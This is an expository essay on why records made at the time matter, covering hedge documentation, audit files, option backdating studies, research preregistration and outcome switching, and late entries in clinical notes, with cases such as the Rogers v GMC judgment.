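In the last row, the company books a gain as ordinary profit, but if the contract loses money, it claims the contract was a hedge all along and moves the loss into the reserve. On average, it reports a profit of 1 million this year from a contract that had an expected value of zero when it signed.

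The loss is only postponed until the sale takes place, so the average over both years is still zero. To keep the advantage, the company would have to sign bigger contracts each year or attach its losses to sales further in the future. This is one reason the paperwork has to be so specific about the hedged item. Under the American rule, a company may hedge the first 15,000 units of a product that it sells in a given three months, but not the last 15,000, because nobody can tell which units those are until the three months have ended.

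This arithmetic is the same whatever the company's reason for signing the contract. A treasurer who was betting on the exchange rate could still write a respectable hedge document if the company had a suitable sale to protect. The stated strategy would be a rationalization, but the rule would still work as long as the date was true, because the company would have given up the option of booking a gain and deferring a loss.

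IFRS 9 also requires a company that has designated a hedge to keep using hedge accounting until the hedge no longer qualifies, for instance because the contract expires or the company sells it. Otherwise a company could designate every contract at the start and withdraw the designation from those that began to gain value.

A company without the documents cannot use hedge accounting, even if everyone agrees that the contract was a hedge. Deloitte adds that a general risk policy is not enough, because the company must document each hedge individually. A company that completes the documents late can defer gains and losses from then on, but not earlier ones. The accounting firm Grant Thornton lists this ban on retrospective hedge accounting among the features that IFRS 9 kept from the previous standard. An honest company that forgot the paperwork therefore gets the same treatment as one that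 was waiting to see the result.

American standard-setters have relaxed this requirement over the years. Since an amendment in 2017, a company can often finish its first numerical test of a hedge some weeks after the hedge begins, as long as it uses the figures that applied at the start. Private companies outside finance get more time, and when the hedge begins they need to record only the hedging relationship, the contract, the hedged item and the risk. Deloitte gives the example of a piano maker that takes out an interest rate swap on 15 July and has its annual accounts ready the following 15 May. It can run its first test ten months after taking out the swap, using July's data.

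Most of this relief looks harmless, since doing a calculation late doesn't change the result. But private companies can also delay choosing how to test the hedge, one of the choices the American rule was meant to keep free of hindsight. Those that use a simple swap to hedge a variable-rate loan can put off all the paperwork until their next annual accounts are ready. They could, in principle, wait to see which way interest rates moved before writing anything down.

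The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) is reviewing the hedge accounting rules in IFRS 9. It asked the public for evidence on 28 September 2026 and will take comments until 26 January 2027 (*Post-implementation Review of IFRS 9*, 2026). Its staff had already consulted companies, auditors, investors and regulators, most of whom thought the rules were working as intended (*Feedback analysis*, 2026). They still disagree about what goes into the documents. A company may hedge a future sale only if the sale is "highly probable", and the staff heard that companies generally want more flexibility in applying those words, while auditors want more discipline.

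None of this shows how many companies would cheat if they could designate hedges afterwards. The IASB's *Review of academic literature* (2026) covers eleven works, with findings on matters such as how many companies adopted the standard, how much their earnings vary and how investors interpret the hedge reserve, but none of its main findings concerns whether the documentation rule prevents designation after the fact. For hedges, the case for the rule rests on the arithmetic and on the reasonable guess that some companies would designate afterwards if they gained a million by it.

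### Audit files that can grow but not shrink

The rule for auditors leaves more room for late evidence. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) supervises the audits of companies that sell shares to the public in the United States. Its standard on audit documentation, *AS 1215*, requires auditors to record what they did, what evidence they found and what they concluded. An experienced auditor with no connection to the audit should be able to follow the file and see who did the work, who reviewed it and when.

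Before releasing the audit report, the auditor must finish all the necessary work and the supervisors must finish reviewing the file. The firm then has 14 days to put the final file in order, but not to do more auditing.

PCAOB (2024) cut the time auditors have to assemble their final documentation from 45 days to 14. The new limit applies first to firms that reported on more than 100 companies in 2024, for financial years starting on or after 15 December 2024. Other firms got one more year, so many of them will first meet the limit in early 2027, when they finish auditing their clients' 2026 accounts. Bramwell reports in *New PCAOB Rules Would Push Auditors to Assemble Final Documentation More Quickly* that one board member noted that electronic files take less time to assemble. A shorter period also leaves less opportunity to alter the papers improperly.

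Once the file is complete, nobody may delete or discard anything in it for at least seven years. The auditor may add to it, but only by visible amendment, which keeps the original and shows who prepared the addition, when and why. A reader can see what the file contained when the auditor signed the report and decide how much weight to give the later material.

Sometimes an auditor finds after the deadline that the file does not show whether the team carried out a necessary check, such as counting the stock in a client's warehouse. The auditor must then work out whether the count took place and, if it did, prove it with persuasive evidence from outside the file. Under PCAOB rules, an oral explanation alone is not enough, though it can help to clarify written evidence. A count sheet that the warehouse manager signed on the day of the count might be enough. If the auditor cannot prove that the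 team did the work, the firm has to treat the gap as a possible failure of the audit itself.

This approach falls between the American courts' exclusion rule and simply believing the auditor. An auditor can explain the work afterwards, but the weight of that explanation depends on evidence other than the auditor's own word.

Auditors must also keep information that contradicts their conclusions on important matters, and records of how the team resolved any disagreement. A team member who still disagrees at the end should record the disagreement. These duties partly fill the gaps that Ericsson and Simon warned of in records made at the time.

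The rule can't stop someone from lying about dates. Compliance Chief 360's *PCAOB Hits Audit Partner with Record $150,000 Penalty* describes a case at SKP, an accounting firm that was expecting an inspection in 2021. A partner named Taylor led colleagues in altering and backdating papers from 2019 audits for months, and the firm gave the papers to the inspectors. The inspectors noticed that the modification dates in the firm's audit software did not fit. When they pointed this out, Taylor made false statements about whether anyone had altered the papers.

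A 14-day limit would probably have made little difference here, because the alterations came long after even a 45-day limit had passed. The software was more useful because it recorded each change as it happened, whereas Taylor's team could enter any date they chose on the papers by hand.

Automatic dates are useful only if someone checks them, and the PCAOB has recently brought fewer cases. It took 37 disciplinary actions against auditors in 2025, down from 51, and its fines fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). The fall coincided with a change of leadership, so it is poor evidence that auditors have become more honest.

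### Pricing files for the tax return

Multinational groups can shift profit to a low-tax country through the prices their subsidiaries charge one another. Tax authorities therefore expect these "transfer prices" to match what unrelated companies would have agreed. In the United States, a company whose transfer prices are badly wrong can face a penalty on top of the unpaid tax, but a written analysis of how it set the prices can help protect it from the penalty.

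According to the IRS's *LMSB Commissioner Directive*, instructions to examiners who deal with large and mid-size businesses, the documents recording a company's analysis must exist when it files its tax return, with two exceptions. The company must hand over the documents within 30 days of a request.

But a company files its return after the tax year has ended, when it knows how much each subsidiary earned. It could set its prices in January for one reason, then see the year's results and write an analysis that justifies the prices on other grounds before it files. The analysis would satisfy this rule, which requires only that it be contemporaneous with the return, but it would be a post hoc justification of the prices.

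### Stock options and the two-day rule

The best evidence on whether recording decisions promptly prevents abuse comes from executive pay. A stock option gives an executive the right to buy the company's shares later at a fixed price. Companies have usually set that price at the market price on the grant date, partly because earlier accounting rules let them avoid recording an expense if they did so.

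This gave companies a reason to lie about the grant date. If the shares cost $80 three weeks ago and $100 today, a company that grants an option today but dates it three weeks back gives the executive an immediate gain of $20 a share. Its accounts show an ordinary option with no gain built in. In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, alleged that the software company Peregrine Systems had done this systematically. Between quarterly board meetings, its option administrator had looked back for the day with the lowest share price and declared it the grant date. The SEC said the company had understated its expenses by about $90 million.

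Slow reporting made backdating easy. Executives could often wait until 45 days after the end of the company's financial year to tell the SEC about an option grant. From 29 August 2002, they had to report grants within two business days.

Heron and Lie (2006), in *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?*, used the new deadline to test two explanations for why share prices tended to fall before an option grant and rise after it. Executives might have been arranging grants just before good news, or companies might have been picking the grant dates afterwards. Only the second explanation depends on slow reporting, so if it was right, the pattern should shrink under the new deadline.

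The pattern shrank a great deal after the rule changed. The two economists compared each company's returns with what general market movements would have predicted. Before the change, large companies' shares fell 5.6% relative to that benchmark over roughly the 30 trading days before a grant, then gained 3.7% on it over the next 30. After the change, both the fall and the gain were 1.0%. The economists studied 3,735 grants to chief executives under the new rule. The pattern disappeared where the executive reported the grant within a day and was strongest where the report took four days or more.

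Heron and Lie accept that executives may have behaved better partly because investors were watching them after the recent collapses of Enron and WorldCom. But executives were under the same scrutiny whether they reported quickly or slowly, so this doesn't explain why only the slow reports still showed the pattern.

Heron and Lie's next study, *What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated* (2009), estimated how many grants companies had manipulated. For each grant, they subtracted the share's return in the 20 trading days before the grant from its return in the 20 days after. If companies chose dates honestly, about half of these differences should be negative by chance, but the difference should be positive when a company picked the date because the price was at a low point.

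If 200 of 1,000 grants are manipulated, all 200 will have positive differences, and so will about half of the other 800. That leaves about 400 negative differences, or 40% of the total. A researcher who knows only the share of negative differences, *q*, can work out the share of manipulated grants, *p*. Since *q* = ½(1 − *p*), *p* = 1 − 2*q*. With *q* at 0.40, *p* is 0.20, which matches the 200 manipulated grants in 1,000.

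The method assumes that honest grants split evenly between positive and negative differences. Heron and Lie checked this by giving the same companies random grant dates, and 48% of the differences were positive. Because this is slightly less than half, their estimates may be slightly too low. The method can't show that any particular grant was manipulated, and it also counts other tricks, such as granting options just before good news.

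Their data covered 39,888 grants at 7,774 companies from 1996 to 2005. The main estimates are for grants at the market price that did not follow a yearly schedule, because a company has little to gain from backdating options granted at other prices and little chance to backdate scheduled ones.

| Grants | Estimated share manipulated |
|---|---|
| Before 29 August 2002 | 23.0% |
| From 29 August 2002, all | 10.0% |
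| From 29 August 2002, reported within two business days | 7.0% |
| From 29 August 2002, reported late | 19.9% |

Across the whole sample, the estimate was only 0.3% for grants reported within one day. That also suggests the other tricks were rare, because a company could still grant options just before good news and report them the same day.

The fall from 23.0% to 10.0% is better evidence of the deadline's effect than the 0.3%, because it includes both prompt and late reports. The 0.3% is hard to attribute to fast reporting, since companies that report within a day may be the ones that never meant to cheat. Lateness can also be a symptom of backdating, because a company that picks a date ten days in the past has already missed the deadline. Some of the fall may reflect the mood after Enron, but together with the earlier study's results on reporting delays, it makes a strong case that the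 deadline prevented a lot of backdating.

The deadline probably reduced manipulation mainly by leaving companies fewer days to choose from, rather than by making anyone more scrupulous. Some manipulation was still possible within two days. Heron and Lie estimated that 11.8% of grants reported exactly two days after their stated date were manipulated, when they compared returns over two days instead of twenty. Many executives also ignored the rule at first. On-time reporting rose from 66% of grants in the last months of 2002 to 87% by 2005.

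It also matters who received the record. The SEC published each report a day after receiving it, so a company couldn't quietly change the date later. An audit firm keeps its own files, which is why Taylor's team could obtain them. But each of the five largest audit firms had clients that manipulated grants, so auditors did not reliably stop backdating.

### Templates and conclusions chosen in advance

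Much of the paperwork these rules produce is boilerplate. *Achieving hedge accounting in practice under IFRS 9*, a guide from the audit firm PwC, ends with a template for hedge documentation. A company can reuse the same paragraph about its risk strategy for every hedge it signs.

Stock phrases do little harm in hedge documentation, because each time the company must still name the contract, the hedged sale and the test it will use, and these details prevent cheating. They are worse in an audit file, which is supposed to let a stranger follow the auditor's judgement. If the file says only that the team "considered management's assumptions and found them reasonable", the reviewer can tell that someone wrote the sentence before the deadline, but not how the team reached its conclusion.

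A more serious problem is a document written on time to support a conclusion that someone has already reached. An audit partner might accept a client's generous valuation of a factory because the client is important to the firm, then have the team write a careful memo defending it before the audit report comes out. Auditors must keep any contradictory evidence they find, but a team that has already been given its conclusion has little reason to look for it.

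The hedge rule avoids this problem because the company must commit before anyone knows whether the contract will gain or lose. The two-day rule nearly avoids it, since share prices have little time to move. An auditor can satisfy the documentation standard after making up their mind, and a company can write its pricing file after seeing the year's profits. The deadlines for those documents limit the time people have to build a justification, but don't require them to start before they know what they want to justify.

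## Preregistration: the analysis fixed before the data are seen

In preregistration, researchers write down their hypothesis, methods and planned analysis before they see the data, and put the dated plan where other people can read it. This is meant to stop them from choosing what to test, or how to test it, after looking at the data. Similarly, a company that could wait for a contract's result before calling it a hedge would report more profit than it should.

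This would be useful even if researchers had perfect memories and no hindsight bias, because the main problem is one of arithmetic.

### How extra tests produce false findings

Researchers usually calculate a p-value, which is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as theirs if the effect they are looking for did not exist. If the p-value is below 5%, they call the result statistically significant. So when there is no real effect, a single test has a 5% chance of producing a false positive.

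The risk of a false positive grows with each additional test. When there is no real effect, each test has a 95% chance of giving a correct negative result. The chance that *k* independent tests are all negative is 0.95^*k*, so the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^*k*, or 22.6% for five tests and 40.1% for ten. Running ten tests and reporting only the one that worked is called p-hacking. A reader who sees only that test will assume a 5% risk of a false positive when the risk was 40%.

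In practice, different analyses of the same data overlap, so the formula overstates the risk. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, measured the risk by simulation. They generated 15,000 random samples with no real effect and counted how often at least one of several ordinary analyses gave a significant result.

| What the researcher can decide after seeing the data | False positives |
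|---|---|
| Which of two related outcomes to report, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add 10 people per group to the original 20 | 7.7% |
| Whether to take account of gender | 11.7% |
| Whether to drop one of three experimental conditions | 12.6% |
| All of the above | 60.7% |

The choice of outcome involves three tests, which would give a false-positive rate of 14.3% if they were independent. The simulated rate is lower because the outcomes are correlated. But a researcher free to make all four choices is more likely than not to find an effect that isn't there.

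Simmons and colleagues also showed this with 20 students, who listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental track and then gave their dates of birth. Using this kind of flexibility, the researchers found that the students who heard the Beatles song were nearly a year and a half younger than the others (p = 0.040).

Simmons and colleagues did not think most researchers who do this are dishonest. They looked at about 30 psychology articles and found no agreement on which reaction times were too fast to count. Some excluded anything under 100 milliseconds and others anything under 300. Either limit is defensible, so a researcher who tries both can sincerely come to prefer the one that gives a significant result. The paper's technical justification would then be a rationalization, because the researcher chose the limit for the result it gave.

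Researchers can also choose the hypothesis itself too late. A 1998 paper by Kerr called this hypothesizing after the results are known, or HARKing. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) describes a typical case in which a researcher notices an interesting pattern, fits a theory to it, and reports both as if the theory had come first. Looking for patterns is legitimate, and many good hypotheses start that way. But presenting a post hoc justification as a prediction misleads readers into thinking the data had a fair chance of proving it wrong.

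### From the plan to the published paper

Preregistration works only if someone compares the published paper with the plan. *RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the comparison with an invented trial of a weekly diabetes drug. Before recruiting any patients, the researchers enter the trial in a public registry, as US and European law requires for many clinical trials. They state that they will recruit 300 people and that the primary outcome, the main result used to judge the drug, will be the average change in a measure of blood sugar after 24 weeks.

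The published paper instead reports the share of patients whose blood sugar fell below a certain level, and doesn't mention the change. This is called outcome switching. A drug can look better on one of these measures than the other, and the researchers may have calculated both. The paper also reports that only 212 people took part, because recruitment was slow. This deviates from the plan too, but it is disclosed and has an innocent explanation. It takes some expertise to tell which differences matter.

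Researchers can still change a preregistered plan. CONSORT, the standard guideline for reporting clinical trials, lets them change their outcomes after a trial has started if they report and explain the change in the paper. They can also run unplanned analyses if they label them exploratory. In this respect preregistration is closer to the audit rules, which allow labelled additions, than to the American courts' exclusion rule.

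Under ordinary preregistration, a journal can still reject a paper because its results are dull. With a registered report, the researchers submit their plan, reviewers assess it, and the journal provisionally accepts the paper before anyone runs the experiment. The researchers then have much less reason to hunt for a positive result, and the reviewers can point out design flaws while there is still time to fix them. Chambers proposed this format for psychology in 2013, although Maziarz notes in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* that parapsychologists had already tried something similar.

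### Do registered studies find less?

If researchers have been turning chance results into findings, positive results should become rarer once they have to commit in advance. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards.

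All of the later trials had registered their primary outcome before publication, and none of the earlier ones had. Kaplan and Irvin also found that 12 of the 25 later trials showed significant benefits on some other cardiovascular measure. Those trials might have been reported as successes if the researchers had been free to choose the outcome afterwards. This is better evidence for registration than the fall in positive results alone, because it shows how often researchers could otherwise have switched to a favourable outcome.

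But because the registered trials in this sample are exactly the later ones, the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care had improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to show an extra benefit. The institute had also become more directly involved in running trials. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some other explanations. For example, about the same share of trials used a placebo comparison in both periods, so a shift away from placebos doesn't explain the change in results. They concluded that their design does not allow causal claims.

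In psychology, *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 standard papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the standard papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

The 96% figure for standard papers is hard to believe. Researchers commonly aim for a study large enough to detect a real effect 80% of the time, so even if every hypothesis they tested were true, about one study in five should fail to find the effect. So high a rate suggests that many negative results went unpublished, that researchers found ways to turn them positive, or both.

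The format may not have caused the whole difference. Scheel and colleagues thought that less selective publication and fewer false positives were plausible explanations, but *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) points out that an observational comparison cannot show which was responsible. Researchers also choose whether to submit a registered report, and may prefer the format for hypotheses they doubt. Settling the matter would require randomly assigning scientists to preregister, not to preregister, or to publish only registered reports, and then tracking the success of their theories for years. *Scientific reform* describes this experiment and concludes that it is not feasible.

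Newer comparisons of ordinary preregistration are less encouraging. At the 2025 Peer Review Congress, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues presented *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, which compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 matched studies that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies were no less likely to report significant results, and their effects were not reliably smaller. Their samples were larger, averaging 960 participants against 537. The team concluded that preregistration did not appear to prevent p-hacking.

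In sports science, *The Uptake of Preregistration* (Bennett, Blake and colleagues, 2026) checked 2,006 articles published in 2024 and found a small difference among those that stated a hypothesis. The results fully supported the hypothesis in 45.5% of the preregistered papers and 56.7% of the rest. But 93 of the 134 preregistered papers with a hypothesis had registered a different one or none at all. A plan that doesn't contain the hypothesis can hardly stop anyone from changing it, so the comparison tells us more about the value of a preregistration label than about the value of committing to a prediction.

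According to Maziarz, Brodeur and colleagues studied economics experiments and concluded that a sufficiently detailed analysis plan can reduce p-hacking by leaving researchers fewer choices once they have the data. The evidence as a whole suggests that a detailed plan probably helps and a journal's promise to publish probably helps more, but that registering a vague plan in advance achieves little.

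### Switched outcomes and the journals' replies

Leading medical journals have publicly supported trial registration for years. In late 2015 a team at Oxford tested whether five of them, all listed as CONSORT endorsers, enforced it. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that these journals published over six weeks against each trial's registry entry or an earlier protocol.

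The papers correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes in the plans and 55% of the secondary ones. They also included an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without identifying them as new. The team found undisclosed discrepancies in 58 trials (87%) and wrote to the journal about each one.

The journals published 23 of the 58 letters. *The New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all of theirs. *The Lancet* printed 16 of 20, after an average delay of 150 days. The *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* accepted all seven letters they received between them, at least online.

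Some editors defended the changes. Those at *Annals* wrote that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship", and that a trial's original outcomes sometimes turn out to be badly chosen. That is true, but CONSORT already lets researchers change outcomes if they declare the change, and the papers had declared only 14% of their new outcomes. Editors at *The New England Journal* said there was no space to report every planned outcome, although its papers included unplanned ones. They also said that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, which the Oxford team had found took between one and seven hours per trial.

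A single undisclosed change to a minor outcome was enough to trigger a letter and so count towards the 87%, and the team did not judge whether any change would mislead a doctor. Evidence that switching outcomes biases results comes from an earlier review of 27 studies, which Goldacre and colleagues cite. In the median study, 31% of trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. Eight of the studies checked the effect on significance and found that switching favoured significant results in half the trials.

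*Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials* (Forbes, Lackey and colleagues, October 2026) suggests that things have not improved much, at least in sleep medicine. The main American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, lets researchers edit an entry but keeps the older versions. The study compared the first and latest versions for 54 trials. In 26 of them (48%), the researchers had made a major change to a primary outcome, such as adding one, removing one or measuring it differently.

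If moderate changes are included, 51 of the 54 trials had altered their outcomes. Almost all of those changes appeared in the registry after the researchers had finished collecting data on the primary outcome, and some appeared after publication. Only three of the published papers mentioned a change. Many of the edits were clarifications, though, and the two reviewers who graded the changes agreed only moderately about how serious they were. The registry's history is close to a visible amendment, but it usually lacks the reason for each change, so readers can't tell whether the researchers were correcting an entry or switching to a different outcome.

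Disclosure is not difficult when researchers want to do it. Bennett and colleagues preregistered their own study, predicting that 15–25% of sports science papers would be preregistered. They found 10% and reported that their prediction had failed. They had also planned to analyse four tiers of journals separately, but combined the bottom two because the lowest tier had published so few articles. They disclosed the change and put the originally planned analysis in a supplement so that readers could check whether the change made a difference.

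### Plans that nobody could break, or nobody checks

A researcher who registers a vague plan can follow it and still choose among dozens of analyses. A plan only to "compare reaction times between groups", for example, lets the researcher choose any cutoff for excluding fast or slow responses. Cummins and colleagues cite several studies that found registrations often contain too little detail to tell whether the researchers departed from them.

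A plan can be vague without the researchers intending to leave themselves room. Maziarz describes a study by Van Drimmelen and colleagues, who observed a team running a preregistered clinical trial in the Netherlands. The team made some decisions without considering alternatives, and could not have put them in the plan because they did not know they were making them. Ericsson and Simon found the same weakness in people's spoken reports of their thinking, which leave out whatever has become automatic.

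Even a precise plan is of little use if nobody reads it. In a survey published in 2013, only 34.3% of medical journal reviewers said they had looked at a trial's registry entry in the previous two years. Cummins and colleagues built RegCheck, a free tool that uses a language model, to make it quicker to compare a paper with its plan. The user chooses what to compare, such as sample size or primary outcome. The tool finds the relevant passages in both documents and uses the model to assess whether they agree. It shows the quoted passages beside each assessment so that a person can check it. The developers are still evaluating the tool's accuracy, and they let the user decide whether a deviation matters.

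Preregistration also depends on the researcher not having seen the results already. This is easy to ensure when a trial has yet to recruit anyone, but much harder when a language model supplies the data. A researcher can question the model privately, try several analyses, and then register the one that worked. The plan would still carry a genuine date from before the official run. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) argues that traditional preregistration cannot protect such studies. As its title suggests, it proposes registering the analysis for a future model, whose answers nobody can have seen.

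### A retracted paper about rigour

In 2023 *Nature Human Behaviour* published a paper by Protzko and colleagues reporting that newly discovered findings in the social sciences replicated at a high rate when researchers used rigorous methods, including preregistration. One of its authors was the executive director of the Center for Open Science, which promotes preregistration. *Of course it's preregistered. Just give me a sec* (2023) quotes the paper's statement that the team had preregistered all its confirmatory tests, replications and analyses.

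Bak-Coleman and Devezer compared that statement with the project's files. In *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, they reported that the team had not preregistered the analyses of replicability, and that replicability was not the project's original subject. The team had first set out to study whether merely investigating a phenomenon could make the effect decline.

The journal investigated for more than seven months and retracted the paper in September 2024. It said in its notice that the paper had misstated the hypotheses the project was designed to test, and that its authors had chosen outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data. A computer scientist whom the journal had asked to review the dispute wrote in a blog post that, before publication, reviewers had raised the lack of detail about the pilot studies (Jessica, 2024, *Well, today we find our heroes flying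 along smoothly…*).

The case is embarrassing for supporters of preregistration, but it also shows why dated plans are useful. Bak-Coleman and Devezer could prove their point because the project's earlier plans were still public. The journal failed by publishing the paper without establishing that the plan covered its main claim. Correcting the record took two critics and a long investigation, which is far more scrutiny than most papers receive.

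### Whether the date matters to the evidence

Suppose two teams report that a drug lowers blood pressure in women over sixty, with identical data and p-values. One team registered that prediction in advance. The other tested the drug in twenty groups of patients, found one in which it seemed to work, and then wrote the hypothesis. The timing of the hypothesis doesn't affect whether the drug works in these women, so why should readers trust the two papers differently?

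Szollosi and colleagues (2020), in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, argue that preregistration does little to make a test more informative. They say a statistical test is informative about a theory only if the statistical model represents that theory well. If a theory is so loose that it could explain either a rise or a fall in blood pressure, fixing the analysis in advance will not make the test informative. They also doubt the more modest claim that writing a plan makes researchers think harder and so develop better theories.

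Lakens (2025), in the lecture slides *Preregistration*, cites a survey in which researchers named better planning as one of the main benefits of preregistration. This is their own impression, and better planning need not lead to better theories. Some supporters concede that the practice has limits. *Why I like preregistration* (2025) holds that it makes bad science harder to do but does not turn bad science into good science.

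The best reply to Szollosi and colleagues uses the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea that a test is severe if a false hypothesis would probably fail it. If the drug does nothing, the team that registered one prediction had a 5% chance of a false success. The team that tried twenty groups had a 64% chance of at least one, assuming the tests were independent. The data for women over sixty are the same in both papers, but the second team's hypothesis faced a much less severe test. Lakens argues that the purpose of preregistration is to let others see this difference, which they could not see from the final papers alone.

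This answers the question about the two teams, but it makes the date matter only as evidence of what the researchers did, and other evidence might serve as well. Mark Rubin, a critic of preregistration, has argued that readers don't need to know when researchers made their choices if the researchers can show their integrity in other ways. In a "multiverse" analysis, for instance, they run every reasonable version of the analysis and publish all the results. A reader who can see that the drug failed in nineteen groups out of twenty doesn't need a dated plan. But this works only if the researchers reveal all the groups and outcomes they measured, and an early public plan is a good way to hold them to that.

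Deviations from the plan are a harder problem. Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration, Severity, & Deviations*, argues that a plan helps readers judge severity only if researchers are not allowed to depart from it. Lakens thinks that some departures make a study better, for example when the data violate an assumption behind the planned test. Both points seem right, but to judge how severe the revised test was, readers need to know whether the researchers would have made the same change if the planned test had given them the result they wanted. A deviation report can give a good technical reason for the change, but it can't show that the researchers would have acted on that reason regardless of the result. Researchers can help most by also reporting the planned analysis, so that readers can see whether the change affected the conclusion.

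Maziarz raises a different objection that would apply even if every researcher wrote a perfect plan and kept to it. Journals prefer surprising results, and many findings depend on small details of design. A team can therefore study published work and register a design that it expects to give a different answer, which Maziarz calls "pre-hacking". The plan might justify the design on scientific grounds when the team chose it for its chance of publication. Like the treasurer who documents a bet as a hedge, the team can no longer change its choice after seeing the result, so its individual test can still be sound. But if many teams do this, journals can fill with carefully preregistered studies that contradict one another.

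## Clinical records: notes made at the time and visible corrections

Medicine lets people add to a patient's record at any time, provided that readers can see what they added and when. If a doctor remembers on Friday that Monday's patient is allergic to penicillin, the allergy should still go in the file because the next doctor needs to know about it. Auditors amend their files in much the same way, but a patient's record stays in use for as long as the patient needs care.

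### How to make a late entry

In Britain, *Good medical practice*, the General Medical Council's standards for doctors, requires records to be clear, accurate, contemporaneous and legible. It defines contemporaneous as made at the time of the events or as soon as possible afterwards, so a GP who sees patients all morning and can only finish the notes at lunchtime meets this requirement.

The MDU's *Effective record keeping*, advice from a British organisation that helps doctors facing complaints, lists three uses for a note: reminding the doctor what happened, informing colleagues who see the patient later, and providing evidence if someone questions the care. These uses can conflict, because a colleague with only ten minutes wants a short note and a doctor who fears a complaint may prefer a long one.

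Clinical trials use a more detailed standard, ALCOA, under which data should be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. When a nurse measures a volunteer's blood pressure, for example, the record should legibly show the reading and who took it. The nurse should write the reading down at the time, the trial should keep that first record or a reliable copy, and the number should match the machine's display. An inspector can check most of this from the document and its history, but these can't establish that the reading is accurate, because a false one can also be signed and correctly timed.

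ICH's *Guideline for Good Clinical Practice E6(R3)* (2025), the latest revision of the international guideline for trials, applies these tests to the original records on each participant and adds that the records should be complete. Anyone who changes a record must keep the old entry readable, make the change traceable and explain it where necessary. The revision took effect in the European Union on 23 July 2025, according to the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6 Good clinical practice*. A second annex, on designs such as decentralised trials and trials that use real-world data, takes effect there on 15 January 2027.

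Late entries in ordinary care follow the same principle. Suppose a GP sees a man with chest pain in May, discusses his past work with asbestos and refers him to a lung clinic, but doesn't mention the asbestos in the note. A scan in August shows cancer, and the GP rereads the file and notices the omission.

The GP should leave the May note unchanged and add a new entry with the August date and their own name. The GP should state in it which appointment it concerns, the missing fact and the reason for adding that fact now, for instance that the diagnosis prompted a review of the file. If a paper note contains a mistake, such as the wrong drug, the GP should cross out the mistake with a single line so that it stays readable, then add the correction with a date and signature.

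A later reader then knows that the GP wrote about the asbestos after learning of the cancer, and can allow for hindsight. The reader can also see what the GP thought worth recording in May.

### What an audit log can show

In a real case much like this one, the GP typed the new text into the old notes instead. The High Court's *Patricia Rogers, R (on the application of) v The General Medical Council* (2024) concerned Victor Loder, whose GP, Faisal Patel, referred him to a lung clinic on 26 May 2015. The practice learned on 13 August that Loder had cancer. Six days later, Patel expanded the notes of two earlier appointments without dating or explaining the changes. He added a mention of asbestos and wrote that Loder had denied having a cough, weight loss or shortness of breath.

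Loder asked for his records in September, but the copy he received did not make the changes obvious. He died the following January. His partner, Patricia Rogers, discovered the changes only in January 2020, when she obtained the audit trail, the record software's log of who changed an entry, when, and what they changed. A printed note normally shows only the latest wording.

Rogers said some of the additions were false. Patel said they were true, and that he had wanted to set out his thinking more fully. The GMC's case examiners, who decide whether a doctor should face a tribunal, concluded that nobody could prove the additions untrue. Patel's referral letter from the day of the May appointment had already mentioned the asbestos and the lack of respiratory symptoms. The examiners therefore thought the allegations of dishonesty failed too.

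Judge Richard Williams found their approach to accuracy reasonable but rejected the last step. He wrote that "an accurate retrospective entry can still be dishonestly motivated". For example, a doctor might try to prevent a complaint by passing off a true addition as part of the original note. The judge did not decide whether Patel had done this, but told the GMC to reconsider that allegation and two others.

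The GMC's expert thought the additions were probably helpful in themselves, but said that because Patel had mixed them into the old notes, nobody could rely on either the original or the amended version. That seems slightly too strong, since the log still separated the old text from the new. But before 2020 Rogers had only the amended copy, and nothing in it would have led a reader to ask for the log.

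An unmarked change can also ruin a clinician's defence against a malpractice claim. *Late electronic medical record entries create indefensible ED malpractice claims* (2018) describes an American physician assistant who altered an emergency patient's chart three days after a bad outcome. The plaintiff's IT expert found the alteration, and the case quickly became indefensible. According to the article, a change can look self-serving even if the motive was valid.

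Computer timestamps can matter even when nobody has altered the records. In *Amina Shaheen & Anor v Dr Joanna Daish* (2025), the High Court considered a malpractice claim by the family of Ajaz Ahmed, who died of lung cancer at 49. His GP, Joanna Daish, had requested a chest X-ray in February 2019. Under the system she used, he had to go to a walk-in X-ray department to have it done, and he never went. His family claimed she had not told him about the request. Daish could not remember the appointment but said she always told patients.

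The appointment began at 11.14. Daish completed the X-ray request at 11.28, and by 11.29 Ahmed had left and booked his next visit. After he had gone, she decided to prescribe a steroid, and she texted him about it at 11.33.

The judge found that Daish had probably not told Ahmed about the X-ray. The steroid was an afterthought, which made it more likely that the X-ray was one too. Her written plan did not mention the X-ray, although she generally noted such things and her colleagues' notes mentioned the tests they had ordered. The request was in the record only because the software had copied it there. The judge also thought that a man so worried about his health would have gone for the X-ray if he had known about it.

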